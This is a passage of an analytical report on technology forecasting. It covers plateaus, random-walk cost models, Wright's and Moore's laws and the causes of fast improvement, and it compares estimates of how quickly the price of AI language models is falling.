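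The marketing researchers Sood and Tellis found that technologies often go through long periods without improvement, followed by big spurts. Gas-discharge lighting, for example, stagnated for many years and fell behind arc-discharge lighting, then regained the lead after almost 20 years. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) proposed a forecasting model called Step And Wait as an alternative to smooth curves such as Moore's law.

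The next design may also come from a different company. Clayton Christensen's study of the disk drive industry, *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve. Part II* (1992), found that new entrants had an advantage in changing how a product's parts fit together, but not in improving the parts themselves. A stalled market leader is therefore poor evidence that the whole technology has stalled.

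### Plateaus in eleven series

Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts looked for plateaus in 11 long series. He found 23 periods of progress, which lasted 5 to 78 years and averaged 20 years, and 18 plateaus, which lasted 5 to 53 years and averaged 21 years. He judged by eye where each began and ended.

| Measure | Years covered | When progress stopped, and for how long |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel efficiency of tractors | 1920–1970 | 1940 (30 years) |
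| Pulling force of locomotives | 1904–1967 | 1955 (10 years) |
| Efficiency of steam power plants | 1920–1970 | 1933 (5), 1943 (5), 1960 (10) |
| Highest altitude reached by people | 1920–2023 | 1935 (16), 1970 (53) |
| Land speed record | 1898–1997 | 1909 (12), 1939 (24), 1970 (27) |
| Tallest structure | 1950–2020 | 1963 (46) |
| Warmest superconductor | 1910–2020 | 1988 (27) |
| Particle accelerator energy | 1930–2010 | 1935 (5), 1960 (20); slowed without stopping |
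| Peak light intensity | 1936–2010 | 1943 (17), 1976 (19) |
| Optical fibre, data rate × distance | 1975–2000 | 1985 (5) |
| Longest bridge span | 1900–2020 | 1937 (45) |

Taken at face value, these figures give 18 plateaus in about 460 years of progress, or a 4% chance per year that progress stops and about an 18% chance over five years. But Heninger published the series as examples of progress stopping, so they probably overstate how often progress stops. His 18 plateaus also include the two periods when progress in particle accelerators only slowed. On the other hand, several plateaus were still going when the data ended, so the average plateau is longer than 21 years.

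None of the 11 series measures cost. Eight of them are records, which can stand for decades because nobody pays to break them. Apollo 13 set the altitude record on its way around the Moon in 1970. Governments later stopped sending people there, so the plateau in that record is due more to budgets than to the limits of rockets.

Heninger lists several possible causes of plateaus. One is that engineers refine a basic design, which the economist Devendra Sahal calls a "technological guidepost", until they reach its best version. Progress then stalls until there is a new guidepost, as in the S-curve view. Other causes are unrelated to technical limits. For instance, cheap fuel makes an efficient tractor less valuable, and the Second World War diverted researchers to other work.

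The series also reveal little about very rapid progress, because light intensity is the only one known to have sustained it.

### A random walk with drift

Farmer and Lafond developed a way to forecast costs without deciding where each S-curve ends. The usual method fits a straight line to the logarithm of past costs and treats any distance from the line as temporary. They instead assume that log cost follows a random walk with drift:

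yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here yₜ is the log cost in year t, μ is the average yearly change, and nₜ is a random shock. The standard deviation of the shocks, K, is the technology's volatility.

The cost of sequencing a genome fell 21-fold in the year to October 2008. A forecaster using a straight line would have expected the cost to move back towards the old trend, while one using a random walk would have treated the drop as permanent and forecast from the new, lower cost.

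To forecast τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond average the last m yearly changes and assume that this average will continue. The forecast can be wrong for two reasons:

- **Future shocks.** Each year's shock has variance K², so τ years of them contribute K²τ.
- **A wrong estimate of the trend.** The average of m noisy changes has variance K²/m. The forecaster repeats the same mistake every year, so it contributes K²τ²/m.

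Added together, these give

variance of the forecast error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

For a five-year forecast based on 12 yearly changes, the two terms in the brackets are 5 and 2.1, so most of the uncertainty comes from future shocks. The terms are equal when the forecast covers as many years as the data. For longer forecasts, uncertainty about the trend contributes more.

The forecaster also has to estimate K from the same few observations. Farmer and Lafond therefore use a Student t-distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom, which gives extreme errors a higher probability than the normal distribution does.

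### How well does the model forecast?

Farmer and Lafond tested the model by hindcasting, or making forecasts from past dates using only the data available at the time. For each of 53 improving technologies, they used five yearly changes in cost to forecast up to 20 years ahead, then moved forward a year and repeated this. This produced 6,391 forecasts. They divided each error by the technology's estimated volatility to compare errors for steady products like milk with those for erratic ones like memory chips.

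The errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula implies, but the mean squared errors were about twice as large as the simple model predicts. This is probably because the shocks are not independent, since an unusually good year tends to be followed by another. Farmer and Lafond added a parameter, θ, for the share of one year's shock that carries over into the next. A value of 0.63 fits the errors well, and their tests firmly reject a value of zero.

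This correction may hide other problems. When Farmer and Lafond estimated θ directly from the cost series, the average was only about 0.25. The higher value may partly make up for changes in trend that the model leaves out, and they say the model is probably misspecified. S-curves would also produce clusters of good years, although averaging prices over each year can by itself create some carry-over from one year to the next.

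Farmer and Lafond found no significant tendency for their hindcasts to overestimate progress up to 11 years ahead. At longer horizons, technologies improved slightly more slowly than forecast, as we would expect if progress flattens along an S-curve, but few series are long enough to test this.

The best evidence for long exponentials in Farmer and Lafond's study is that forecasts also became more accurate as they used more past data, up to the 16 yearly changes they tested in most detail. If most technologies were on a single S-curve, old data would soon become misleading and a short window would work better.

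However, the choice of technologies biases the results towards persistence, because the hindcasts leave out the 13 series without significant improvement. A technology that improved for a few years and then became more expensive was likely to be among them, but a forecaster at the time couldn't have known to leave it out.

### Faster technologies are more volatile

Farmer and Lafond also found that the faster a technology improves, the more its rate of improvement varies from year to year. Their best linear fit is

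K = 0.02 + 0.76 × log rate

A technology's rate of improvement accounts for 87% of the variation in volatility between technologies. This relationship was unexpected, and it has two possible explanations. Investors may face a trade-off between risk and return, or fast improvement may amplify fluctuations that would otherwise be small.

The slope depends heavily on five fast technologies, and the line fits some of them poorly. It gives a volatility of 0.46 for hard disks and 0.40 for transistors, but the measured values are only 0.32 and 0.24. For DNA sequencing it gives 0.66, but the measured value is 0.83. Two technologies that improve equally fast can therefore differ a lot in how predictable they are.

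High volatility makes forecasts for fast technologies extremely wide. In Farmer and Lafond's data, DNA sequencing has a log rate of 0.84, a volatility of 0.83 and 12 yearly changes. A five-year forecast for a technology with these values works out as follows:

- median log gain = 0.84 × 5 = 4.2, which is a 67-fold fall in cost
- standard deviation = 0.83 × √(5 + 25/12) = 2.21
- one-standard-deviation band = exp(4.2 − 2.21) to exp(4.2 + 2.21), or roughly 7x to 600x

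The true value has about a two-in-three chance of falling within the band. The table compares this forecast with two others for sequencing and one for polyester fibre, the fastest-improving technology outside computing and genomics.

| Technology and data | Log rate | Volatility | Median fall in cost over five years | One-standard-deviation band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polyester fibre, 12 yearly changes | 0.12 | 0.10 | 1.8x | 1.4x to 2.4x |
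| Sequencing, 12 yearly changes | 0.84 | 0.83 | 67x | 7x to 600x |
| Sequencing, with carry-over of 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 67x | 4x to 1,200x |
| Sequencing, only the four fast years to 2011 | 1.71 | 0.93 | 5,100x | 220x to 120,000x |

Allowing for carry-over between years widens the range for sequencing to between 4x and 1,200x, which is more realistic given the hindcasts. With or without carry-over, there is only about a 60% chance that the cost falls by an average of at least 2x a year over the next five years, even though it had fallen by 2.3x a year over the previous 12.

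The cost of sequencing a genome fell from about $5,000 in 2013 to a little over $1,000 in 2018. This four- to fivefold fall was below the simple model's forecast range and near the bottom of the wider range. The result was disappointing, but a single outcome can't refute a forecast this wide.

The last row of the table shows the danger of forecasting from only a technology's best years. In October 2011, a forecaster who looked back no further than 2007 would have predicted a 5,100-fold fall over five years. With all the data since 2001, the median forecast would have been a fall of about 110-fold. The actual fall was about sevenfold. Both forecasts were much too optimistic, but using the longer history removed most of the error.

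### Does production data improve the forecast?

Under Wright's law, cost depends on cumulative production. This is a reason to expect progress to slow, because no product's output can grow exponentially forever. If the law is right, forecasters who know how much of a product will be made should do better than those who only extend the past cost trend.

So far, forecasts from Wright's law have hardly done better than forecasts from Moore's law. When Lafond and colleagues compared the two, they gave Wright's law a large advantage by using actual future production, which a real forecaster would have to guess. Its forecasts were still only slightly more accurate, mainly at the longest horizons, where there were few cases to compare.

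An earlier comparison produced a similar result, with Moore's and Wright's laws roughly tied for first place, according to Farmer and Lafond. It covered 62 technologies and included Goddard's law, which relates cost to annual instead of cumulative production, according to the review *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024).

Lafond and colleagues explain the tie between Wright's law and Moore's law by showing that adding up production over time smooths out its fluctuations. For acrylic fibre, the standard deviation of yearly growth was 0.13 for production but only 0.02 for cumulative production. Cumulative production therefore grows so steadily that it adds little information beyond the passage of time. For solar modules, log cost falls by 0.1209 a year under Wright's law and by 0.1213 under Moore's law.

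Wright's law had no clear advantage for the fastest technologies either. It left less unexplained variation than Moore's law did for transistors and very slightly less for DRAM, but more for hard disks and laser diodes. Lafond and colleagues had no production data for DNA sequencing, the only very rapid case in the collection, so they could not test Wright's law on it.

The two laws will give different forecasts once production slows. If growth in the cumulative production of solar modules halved, for example, Wright's law would predict that their log rate of improvement would also halve, from 0.12 to 0.06.

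Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, expect solar power to reach this point soon. At current growth rates, solar and wind would supply all of the world's useful energy by about 2036, so their growth has to slow before then. Extending the exponential decline in cost gives a median cost for solar electricity of $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050. Wright's law gives $12 to $15, depending on how quickly countries replace fossil fuels. Even after 25 years, the two forecasts differ by less than a factor of two, which Baumgärtner and Farmer consider small compared with other uncertainties.

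Progress can also slow when only part of a technology's cost is falling, as with onshore wind. Turbines have become about 4% cheaper a year, but the other costs of building a wind farm, such as installation and permits, have not declined over the long term. As turbines get cheaper, these other costs make up more of the total. Baumgärtner and Farmer therefore expect the cost of wind power to fall to about $43 per megawatt-hour by 2050 and eventually level off at about $35, even if turbines keep getting cheaper. Solar power has avoided this problem so far because its modules and its other building costs have both fallen by about 12% a year since 1990.

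Baumgärtner and Farmer checked their method by making forecasts without the latest data and comparing them with what happened. The differences were small enough to be due to chance. They also tested how national building costs move relative to the world average. They didn't test the global trends in the same way, because they could learn almost nothing from two short series. Instead, they relied on the earlier hindcasts, so their work adds only limited new evidence that exponential declines persist.

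Past forecasts give more support to extrapolation, at least for solar, where people who expected costs to stop falling were wrong for decades. Baumgärtner and Farmer note that large energy and climate models used to badly overestimate future renewable costs, while forecasts based on past trends did well. They compared their own forecasts with about 570 projections from 13 such models, and 85% of the solar projections still had higher costs than their median forecast. Much of the difference came from outdated starting prices.

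S-curves have been more useful for forecasting how widely people adopt a technology. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) uses them to estimate that solar will supply 18,000 to 290,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2050, with 90% probability. If cumulative production varied by the same factor of 16, Wright's law would imply that modules cost about 2.9 times as much at the bottom of the range as at the top. The methods for fitting S-curves are also unsettled, and *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026) identifies biases in the standard ones.

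### Why not measure the length of very rapid runs directly?

There are too few periods in which a technology improved by at least 2x a year to estimate directly how long they last. Farmer and Lafond's 66 products include one clear period of four years or more, the fall in sequencing costs from 2007 to 2011. If such periods have a constant chance of ending each year, a single four-year period is compatible with an average length of 1 to about 160 years (95% confidence interval).

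Adding four famous, longer runs from computing and optics, which lasted 10 to 22 years, raises the average to 14 years and narrows the confidence interval to between 7 and 42 years. But that interval assumes a random sample, and people remember these cases partly because they lasted. Nobody has made a list of technologies that improved this fast for two or three years and then stopped, so the true average is probably shorter. Two of the five cases also measure record performance instead of cost.

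The run of rapid declines in sequencing costs may not have been a distinct period. If yearly changes had the average and volatility that Farmer and Lafond measured, costs would have had about a 2% chance of falling at least that much in any given four years. The data include nine overlapping four-year periods, so luck could explain the run. The switch to second-generation machines is a better explanation, but we can't confirm it from the cost figures alone.

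Forecasters therefore have to rely on evidence from slower technologies, assuming that all technologies follow the same kind of random process and differ only in speed and volatility. That assumption worked well across the 53 technologies in the hindcasts, most of which became less than 10% cheaper a year. None of them improved by as much as 3x a year on average, so the assumption's accuracy for a technology improving by 5x or 10x a year is unknown.

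## Why do some technologies improve so much faster than others?

The random-walk model takes each technology's rate of improvement as given, so it doesn't explain why hard disks, for example, had a log rate about ten times that of the median product in Farmer and Lafond's data. Researchers have proposed several causes for such differences. Some can operate for decades and others happen only once, so knowing why a technology is improving helps a forecaster judge how long the improvement will last.

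### Getting better by getting smaller

Most machines gain in some ways and lose in others when their size changes, but for decades transistors were an exception. Making a transistor 30% shorter halved its area and power use and let it switch about 40% faster, so the same piece of silicon could perform about 2.8 times as many operations per second (2 × 1.4) without using more power. Shrinking transistors this much every three years improves performance by 1.41x a year, and doing so every two years improves it by 1.67x a year, not counting better design.

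Other technologies improve by getting bigger. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (Basnet and Magee, 2016) cites a finding that doubling the size of a blast furnace cuts costs by about 40%. But steelmakers can't keep doubling furnace size for long. Halving costs every year this way would require a furnace 110 times larger after five years. Shrinking leaves much more room for improvement, because features a thousand times narrower allow a million times as many components in the same area.

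Small features are only one route to rapid progress. *Rapid improvements with no commercial production* (Funk and Magee, 2015) studied 13 technologies that became much better or cheaper before anyone produced them commercially, and traced the gains to new materials, changes in manufacturing processes and smaller features. Jeffrey Funk later wrote in *What Does Innovation Today Tell Us About the US Economy Tomorrow?* (Issues in Science and Technology) that new materials enabled most of the rapid improvements. The 2015 paper did not measure how much each mechanism contributes compared with learning from production.

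### When changing one part means changing others

A technology may also improve slowly because its parts depend on each other. In *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009) built a simple model of this. In the model, an inventor picks a part at random and has to redesign it along with every part that depends on it. Each redesigned part gets a new, random cost, and the inventor keeps the new versions only if together they cost less than the old ones.

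Suppose each part now costs 10 cents, and a redesigned part is equally likely to cost any amount between nothing and $1. If the part affects no others, a redesign has a 10% chance of being cheaper. If it affects one other part, the two new costs must add up to less than 20 cents, which has only a 2% chance.

| Parts redesigned each time | Chance of success at 10 cents a part | Chance of success at 5 cents a part | Growth in total attempts for each halving of cost | Fall in cost per doubling of attempts |
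|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% | 2x | 50% |
| 2 | 2% | 0.5% | 4x | 29% |
| 3 | 0.45% | 0.06% | 8x | 21% |

Success becomes rarer as the parts get cheaper, and it does so much faster when the parts are connected. After many attempts, the model gives

cost ∝ m^(−1/(γd))

where m is the number of attempts, d is the number of parts that each redesign affects, and γ measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of a single part (1 in this example). When γd is 3, cost falls by about 20% per doubling of attempts, which is a typical figure in studies of Wright's law. The total number of parts doesn't affect the long-run rate. A machine with 1,000 independent parts eventually improves as fast as one with ten, although it takes longer to settle into that pace.

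In real designs, some parts have many connections and others have few. The parts that are hardest to improve eventually account for most of the cost, so they determine how fast the whole technology improves. With only one such bottleneck, costs stay flat for long periods and then drop sharply, because a successful redesign is rare but can save a lot. Progress is steadier when several bottlenecks are equally bad, because their fluctuations average out. This could explain some of the long stalls and sudden spurts that Sood and Tellis observed.

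The model may also explain why information technologies improve faster than engines or power lines. Basnet and Magee draw on the engineer Daniel Whitney's comparison of computer chips with machines that carry a lot of power. To transfer power efficiently, connected parts must match electrically, so changing one means changing the other. Chip signals need very little power, so designers can waste some of it to keep the parts independent. Powerful machines also produce more waste heat, and limits on weight often force one part to do several jobs. Chips came to resemble these machines around 2004, when heat began to limit their speed, and their progress slowed.

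Basnet and Magee (2017), in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, tested whether interactions between a technology's parts slow its improvement, using 27 technologies. After reading 60 patents closely, they chose six words or word stems that usually signal a conflict between parts or an unwanted side effect, such as "prevent", "undesirable" and "overcome". They then counted these words in about 100 of the most-cited patents for each technology. The words were most common in patents for aircraft, power transmission, flywheels, wired communication and milling machines, all of which improve by less than 1.2x a year. Technologies whose patents used the words less tended to improve faster, with a correlation of 0.56 between the improvement rate and the inverse of the word count. The correlation stayed positive in each of 20 random groups of 14 technologies.

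A correlation of 0.56 accounts for about 31% of the variation in improvement rates. Medical scanners and 3D printing fit the theory, since their patents use few of these words and both improve quickly, but superconductors have one of the lowest counts and improve slowly. Basnet and Magee also had to drop genome sequencing because its patents contain so many chemical formulas that the word count was meaningless. Causation could also run partly the other way, if inventors in slow, mature fields write more about trade-offs because fewer easy improvements are left.

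### Borrowing from other fields

Inventors also use ideas from other fields, which economists call spillovers. The Wright brothers, for example, thought that flying, like riding a bicycle, required constant control. They watched how birds used their wing tips to avoid rolling over, then worked out how to twist an aeroplane's wings to act like the vanes of a windmill.

Basnet and Magee's 2016 model treats all technologies as drawing on one growing stock of such ideas:

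log rate of a technology = K × A ÷ d

K is the growth rate of the stock of ideas, A measures how strongly performance responds to a change in size or another design variable, and d is the number of connections between parts. A technology with A = 2 and d = 1 has a log rate eight times that of one with A = 1 and d = 4. In this model, spillovers explain why progress is exponential but not why some technologies improve faster than others, because K is the same for all of them.

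The patent evidence points to a larger role for spillovers. Technologies whose patents cite central inventions tend to improve faster, so some fields may be better able than others to use new ideas. But fast progress could also attract inventors to a field and make its patents central. The estimate of genome sequencing's rate of improvement based on centrality was also very low, so the measure evidently misses some important borrowing of ideas.

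Solar modules improved at a moderate pace, becoming 1.14x cheaper a year, even though they borrowed heavily from other industries. Kavlak, Klemun and colleagues (2025), in *Nature of innovations affecting photovoltaic system costs*, traced the innovations behind five decades of falling costs and found that solar equipment benefited from continual advances elsewhere, especially in semiconductors and electronics. For example, solar manufacturers and chipmakers both grow single crystals by pulling them out of molten silicon. But a solar panel has to cover a large area to collect sunlight, so its makers couldn't benefit from shrinking it the way chipmakers benefited from shrinking transistors.

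Spillovers also helped some parts of a solar power system more than others. Factories mass-produce the modules, while mounting and wiring often have to suit a particular roof, and permits depend on local officials. Kavlak and colleagues found smaller cost declines for these other parts. Some of the innovations that helped with them were organisational, such as fast-track permits.

### Growing production

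When production grows exponentially, Wright's law predicts the same steady yearly decline in cost as the generalised Moore's law. Suppose cost falls by 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, and cumulative production doubles every two years. A product that costs $100 today will cost $80 in two years, $64 in four and $51 in six. The cost falls by about 10.6% each year, so a dollar buys about 1.12x as much as it did the year before.

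The general case follows by substitution. If cumulative production x grows at a constant log rate r, then x = exp(rt), and Wright's law, p = p₀ · x^ω, becomes

p = p₀ · exp(ωrt)

This is Moore's law with μ = ωr. In the example, ω is −0.32 and r is 0.35, so μ is −0.11.

The economist Devendra Sahal published this result in 1979. Magee and colleagues found that the same relationship holds when revenue or patents replace production. They also found that it is quite accurate where the exponential and power-law curves fit the data well.

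The equation also shows how fast production would have to grow to make a technology very rapid.

| Fall in cost per doubling of production | Yearly growth in cumulative production needed for 2x a year | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96x | 8 billion-fold |
| 20% | 8.6x | 47,000-fold |
| 40% | 2.6x | 110-fold |
| 50% | 2x | 32-fold |

If costs fall by a typical 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, only a product that starts from almost nothing could grow fast enough for rapid progress, and not for long. Once yearly output stops growing, cumulative production takes longer and longer to double, because each doubling requires twice as many units as the one before. Rapid progress from production alone therefore requires costs to fall by an unusually large percentage with each doubling.

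Growth in production explains only part of the fall in DNA sequencing costs between 2007 and 2011. At NHGRI's centres, the cost per base fell by 40% per doubling of total output in most years, but by 58% per doubling in that period. The cost fell by 8.2x a year in those four years, which at 58% per doubling implies that total output grew by more than 5x a year. At the usual 40% per doubling, that growth would have cut the cost by about 3.5x a year. Even the 3.5x overstates the contribution of production, since output grew so fast partly because sequencing had become cheap.

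Almost every study of Wright's law has the same problem of cause and effect, since people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper. The Second World War provides a natural experiment because governments ordered far more aircraft, ships and other weapons for military reasons, rather than because they had become cheaper. François Lafond, Diana Greenwald and Doyne Farmer studied the cost of American military products in those years. According to *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, they found that growing experience and a time trend independent of production contributed about equally to the fall in costs.

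If the same split applied to solar modules, half of their log rate of 0.13 would come from production and half from other progress. Each doubling of production would itself cut costs by 13%, compared with the 24% that a simple calculation gives. If solar production stopped growing, costs would still fall by about 6% a year, at least for a time. However, wartime factories differed from solar factories in many ways, and the split could easily be different in peacetime.

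Laboratories improved the 13 technologies Funk and Magee studied through deliberate research, which is further evidence that progress doesn't require commercial production. Cumulative production may predict progress well partly because it tends to grow along with efforts to improve a product, such as research, better designs and investment in larger factories.

### Growing research effort

Steady progress can require a large increase in research. The economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues found that keeping chip density doubling every two years took many times more researchers in the 2010s than in the early 1970s. On their account, Moore's law lasted because the semiconductor industry kept expanding its research as each researcher's contribution shrank.

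McNerney and colleagues' model would lead us to expect research productivity to decline. If each change affects three parts, every halving of cost multiplies the total number of attempts needed by eight. Halving the cost every two years therefore requires total attempts to grow by 2.8x a year. Researchers in the model find fewer improvements per attempt because a cheaper design is harder to beat, not because they become less capable. Economists call a similar idea "fishing out", which *Are ideas being fished out?* (Klüppel and Knott, 2022) defines as a slowdown in producing new knowledge as existing knowledge grows. Fishing out is only one possible explanation for declining research productivity.

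Nine of the 28 technologies that Magee and colleagues studied improved steadily, even though patent counts were a poor guide to their performance. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* takes this as a sign that steady progress doesn't depend on growing effort. That conclusion seems too strong, because companies keep some inventions secret and a single patent can represent a week or ten years of work. Better computers and instruments can also let researchers try more designs without any increase in staff or patents.

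The model assumes that attempts are random. Good engineers use their knowledge of earlier designs to choose what to try next, so improving a real technology may take fewer attempts than the model implies. But progress that depends on growing research budgets will probably slow when the budgets stop growing.

### Replacing the underlying method

None of these causes explains the two fastest periods of improvement in the record well. Both came after a new method replaced an old one. Sequencing costs fell 5.5x a year after laboratories switched to second-generation machines, and peak light intensity rose 4.2x a year after the invention of the laser. McNerney and colleagues' model leaves out this kind of change because it keeps the connections between a technology's parts fixed, though they note that inventors often improve a technology by changing those connections. Second-generation sequencing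 did this by removing the need for a separate reaction and capillary run for every fragment.

A new method can also improve for years before it appears in the cost data, because buyers ignore it while it costs more than the old one. Once it becomes cheaper and they switch, much of that earlier progress shows up within a few years. This is consistent with Funk and Magee's finding that technologies can improve a great deal before anyone sells them.

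The switch raises the average rate more when the period measured is shorter. Between October 2007 and October 2011, the cost of a genome fell about 920-fold. At the earlier rate of 1.53x a year, it would have fallen 5.5-fold, so the switch and the improvements that quickly followed it contributed an extra factor of about 170. That factor multiplies the underlying annual rate by 3.6 when spread over those four years, but by only 1.28 when spread over the full 21 years of data.

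A technology could sustain very rapid progress if new methods kept replacing old ones. If it improved at the pace of Moore's law between replacements, it would need a replacement as valuable as second-generation sequencing about every 15 years to average 2x a year. Most of that progress would still come in short bursts, so a forecaster who looked only at a burst would greatly overestimate future progress.

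### Which causes can keep progress going?

Shrinking components has the best record of sustaining fast progress. The number of components per chip doubled every year for 16 years, and the cost of computation fell by 1.9x a year from 1980 to 2006. Many separate software improvements also sustained fast progress, together speeding up mixed-integer optimisation by 1.9x a year for 21 years. In both cases, engineers could repeat the same kind of improvement many times, and no single step accounted for most of the gain. Progress in both cases was slower than in the best years of DNA sequencing.

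Loosely connected parts and easy borrowing from other fields are fairly permanent features of a technology, so a technology that has them should improve faster than others for a long time. But they don't guarantee very rapid progress. The nine computing and communications technologies in the two measured collections had these advantages, and none averaged 2x a year over its whole series.

Growth in production or research can speed up progress for as long as someone pays for it. This growth is easiest to sustain when a technology's budget or output is small, because multiplying it by ten costs little. Rapid progress that depends on such growth should slow as spending becomes large relative to the industry or economy that supports it.

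When a new method replaces an old one, rapid progress usually lasts only a few years, but it can last longer. With lasers, light intensity kept rising fast for 16 years because early lasers were far from the method's limits. The speed of the first few years doesn't show how much a new method can still improve or whether engineers have a repeatable way to improve it, so forecasters should consider both separately.

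## How fast is AI improving on comparable measures?

The AI measure closest to the historical cost data is the price of using a language model of constant quality. Developers charge by the token, a word or piece of a word that the model reads or writes, and they rarely change a model's price once it is on sale. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) tracked thousands of listed prices from January 2025 to July 2026 and found that existing models became only 7% cheaper a year. Buyers save mainly by switching to newer models that do the same work for less. Researchers have measured that saving in three main ways, and their results range from 1.4x to 900x a year.

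### The cheapest model that reaches a given score

Epoch AI started with a benchmark score and the first model to reach it. It then went through later models in order of release and kept each one that matched or beat that score at a lower price than any before it. It fitted a straight line to the logarithms of those prices to get the yearly rate of decline.

The price of scoring at least as well as GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, fell about 313-fold in 21 months, or 27x a year. GPT-4 scored 33% and cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. By December 2024, Microsoft's small model Phi 4 scored 53% and cost $0.12. Epoch AI estimates a fall of 40x a year because its fitted line starts above GPT-4's actual price and ends below Phi 4's.

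Across six benchmarks and many scores, the price of reaching a given score fell by a median of 50x a year. The slowest fall, 9x a year, was for matching GPT-3.5 Turbo on a test of general knowledge. The fastest, 900x a year, was for matching GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond. That figure is much less reliable than it looks, because it is based on four models released within seven months, over which the price fell 63-fold, from $7.50 to $0.12.

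The last of the four was again Phi 4, whose score of 53% equalled GPT-4o's. Epoch AI puts the standard error of its scores on this benchmark at about three percentage points. If Phi 4 had scored slightly lower, it would not have counted, and the next models to lower the price would have been DeepSeek-V3 at $0.48 and Gemini 2.0 Flash at $0.18. A line through the remaining prices falls by about 150x a year, so one borderline score accounts for most of the difference between 150x and 900x.

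### The cost of running a whole test

Price per token doesn't account for how many tokens a model needs. Reasoning models write out many intermediate steps before they answer, so their answers can be expensive even when their tokens are cheap. Epoch AI therefore left these models out. It also checked six of its trends against the full cost of running the test. Where the two measures differed most, one gave a rate of 200x a year and the other 400x.

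*The Price of Progress* includes reasoning models. Its dataset combines the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark with the lowest price any seller charged for them, from April 2024 to November 2025. The main regression is

log(cost of the test) = a + b × logit(score) + c × time

where logit(score) is the logarithm of the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones. The coefficient c gives the yearly change in cost at a fixed score. The leading models in the table below are those that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost.

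| Benchmark | Leading models, annual factor | 90% confidence interval | All models, annual factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3x | 2.4x to 11.5x | 3.8x |
| Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7x | 5.3x to 25.9x | 7.0x |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 4.7x | 0.7x to 32x | 1.6x |

The software estimate is based on only 13 prices, and its interval includes the possibility that costs rose. The science and mathematics estimates are much more certain, and both are far below Epoch AI's median of 50x.

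Newer models can also need fewer tokens to achieve the same result. Epoch AI compared two models that each scored about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens, while in December 2025, GPT-5.2 used about 5 million on a low reasoning setting. The cost of reaching that score fell roughly threefold in eight months, or 5.2x a year, even though the price per token must have nearly tripled. Someone who looked only at token prices would have thought AI was getting more expensive. This is only one pair of models, but Epoch AI roughly estimates that costs generally fall 5x to 10x a year, which is close to the results in *The Price of Progress*.

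The most recent estimate of this kind is higher. In September 2026, Epoch AI announced that the price of AI was falling 13x a year, "faster than any other transformative technology". Zhu attributes the same figure to Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI, who tracked the cheapest way to reach each level of performance since 2023, allowing for different models, reasoning settings and token limits.

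### The average price across the market

Both of these methods follow the best bargains. Zhu instead estimated how the whole range of list prices moved, using 21,024 prices for 3,208 models. To measure quality, he combined 4,605 benchmark scores into a single capability scale. He then fitted

log(price per token) = a + β × capability + month effect

over a series of 13-month windows. The month effects show how the price of a fixed level of capability changes. Statisticians call this a hedonic index, and they have long used the method for computers.

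In a typical window, a model one standard deviation more capable than another cost about 1.75x as much. The average model on sale improved by 1.46 standard deviations over the 18 months to July 2026. At the market price of extra capability, that improvement was worth 0.58 a year in log terms. The average list price rose by 0.07 a year in the same terms, so the constant-quality price fell by 0.51 a year, or a factor of 1.67 (95% confidence interval 1.12 to 2.44).

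The decline came in steps. Half of it occurred in February and September 2025, when the models new to the index included DeepSeek-R1 and two small versions of GPT-5. The index did not fall between January and July 2026, and the fastest decline within the confidence interval for those seven months is 1.4x a year.

An earlier version of the study reported a faster fall of 2.1x a year. That version included August 2026, the only month with prices from live web pages instead of archived ones. The index fell sharply that month because the set of listings changed. Among the 203 models with a price in both July and August, the median price change was zero. In November 2026, Zhu dropped August from the main estimate.

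He also withdrew his earlier result for the price per completed task. He had only one count of each model's tokens, taken in the summer of 2026, and had to apply it to every earlier month, so his confidence intervals for that price include large falls and large rises. The data cover only 14 of the 87 models that set Emberson and Roodman's lowest costs, so the data can't be used to test the 13x figure.

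### Why do the estimates disagree?

Estimates differ most by whether they follow the cheapest model or average over the market. The period matters too, since Epoch AI's 50x comes mostly from 2023 and 2024 and Zhu's 1.67x from 2025 and 2026. But the choice of method probably explains more of the gap than a slowdown does, because an average for the earlier period also fell much more slowly than Epoch AI's estimate. Zhu cites a quality-adjusted OECD index that fell about 80% between March 2023 and January 2025, or 2.4x a year. That index covers more than text models, so the comparison is loose.

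The period matters somewhat, though. Zhu found that the lowest price among models of above-median capability fell by only 1.6x a year, and among the top quarter by 2.3x. This is the part of his work most like Epoch AI's, and it shows far slower declines than Epoch AI found for earlier years.

An average price for AI is closer to the historical data than the price of the best bargain alone, because NHGRI averaged what its sequencing centres actually spent and Nordhaus drew his trend through computers of many kinds. But NHGRI's centres counted only the machines they ran, whereas Zhu's average gives a model that nobody uses the same weight as a popular one. Zhu had usage data from one marketplace for 56 models in 2025. For those models, a simpler version of his index fell by 7x a year when all models counted equally and by 22x when he weighted them by tokens used. The sample is small and covers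 a single year, but it suggests that the price of the AI people actually buy falls faster than the average list price.

#### Margins

*The Price of Progress* separates falling costs from shrinking profit margins by comparing closed models with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Companies selling access to the same open-weight model compete with one another, so their margins should be thin. On mathematics, the cost of using leading models fell 11.7x a year overall but only 4.7x for open-weight ones, so shrinking margins may explain much of the overall fall. On science questions, the two rates were 5.3x and 4.6x, so margins can explain little of the fall. Epoch AI found no clear evidence of shrinking margins in its own data.

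Customers with large contracts may also pay less than the list price, so Zhu's index understates the fall in prices if their discounts grew and overstates it if the discounts shrank. In DNA sequencing, Illumina's market power may have kept prices steady while costs fell. If AI companies sell at a loss to win customers, their prices would overstate the fall in costs.

#### Leaked test questions

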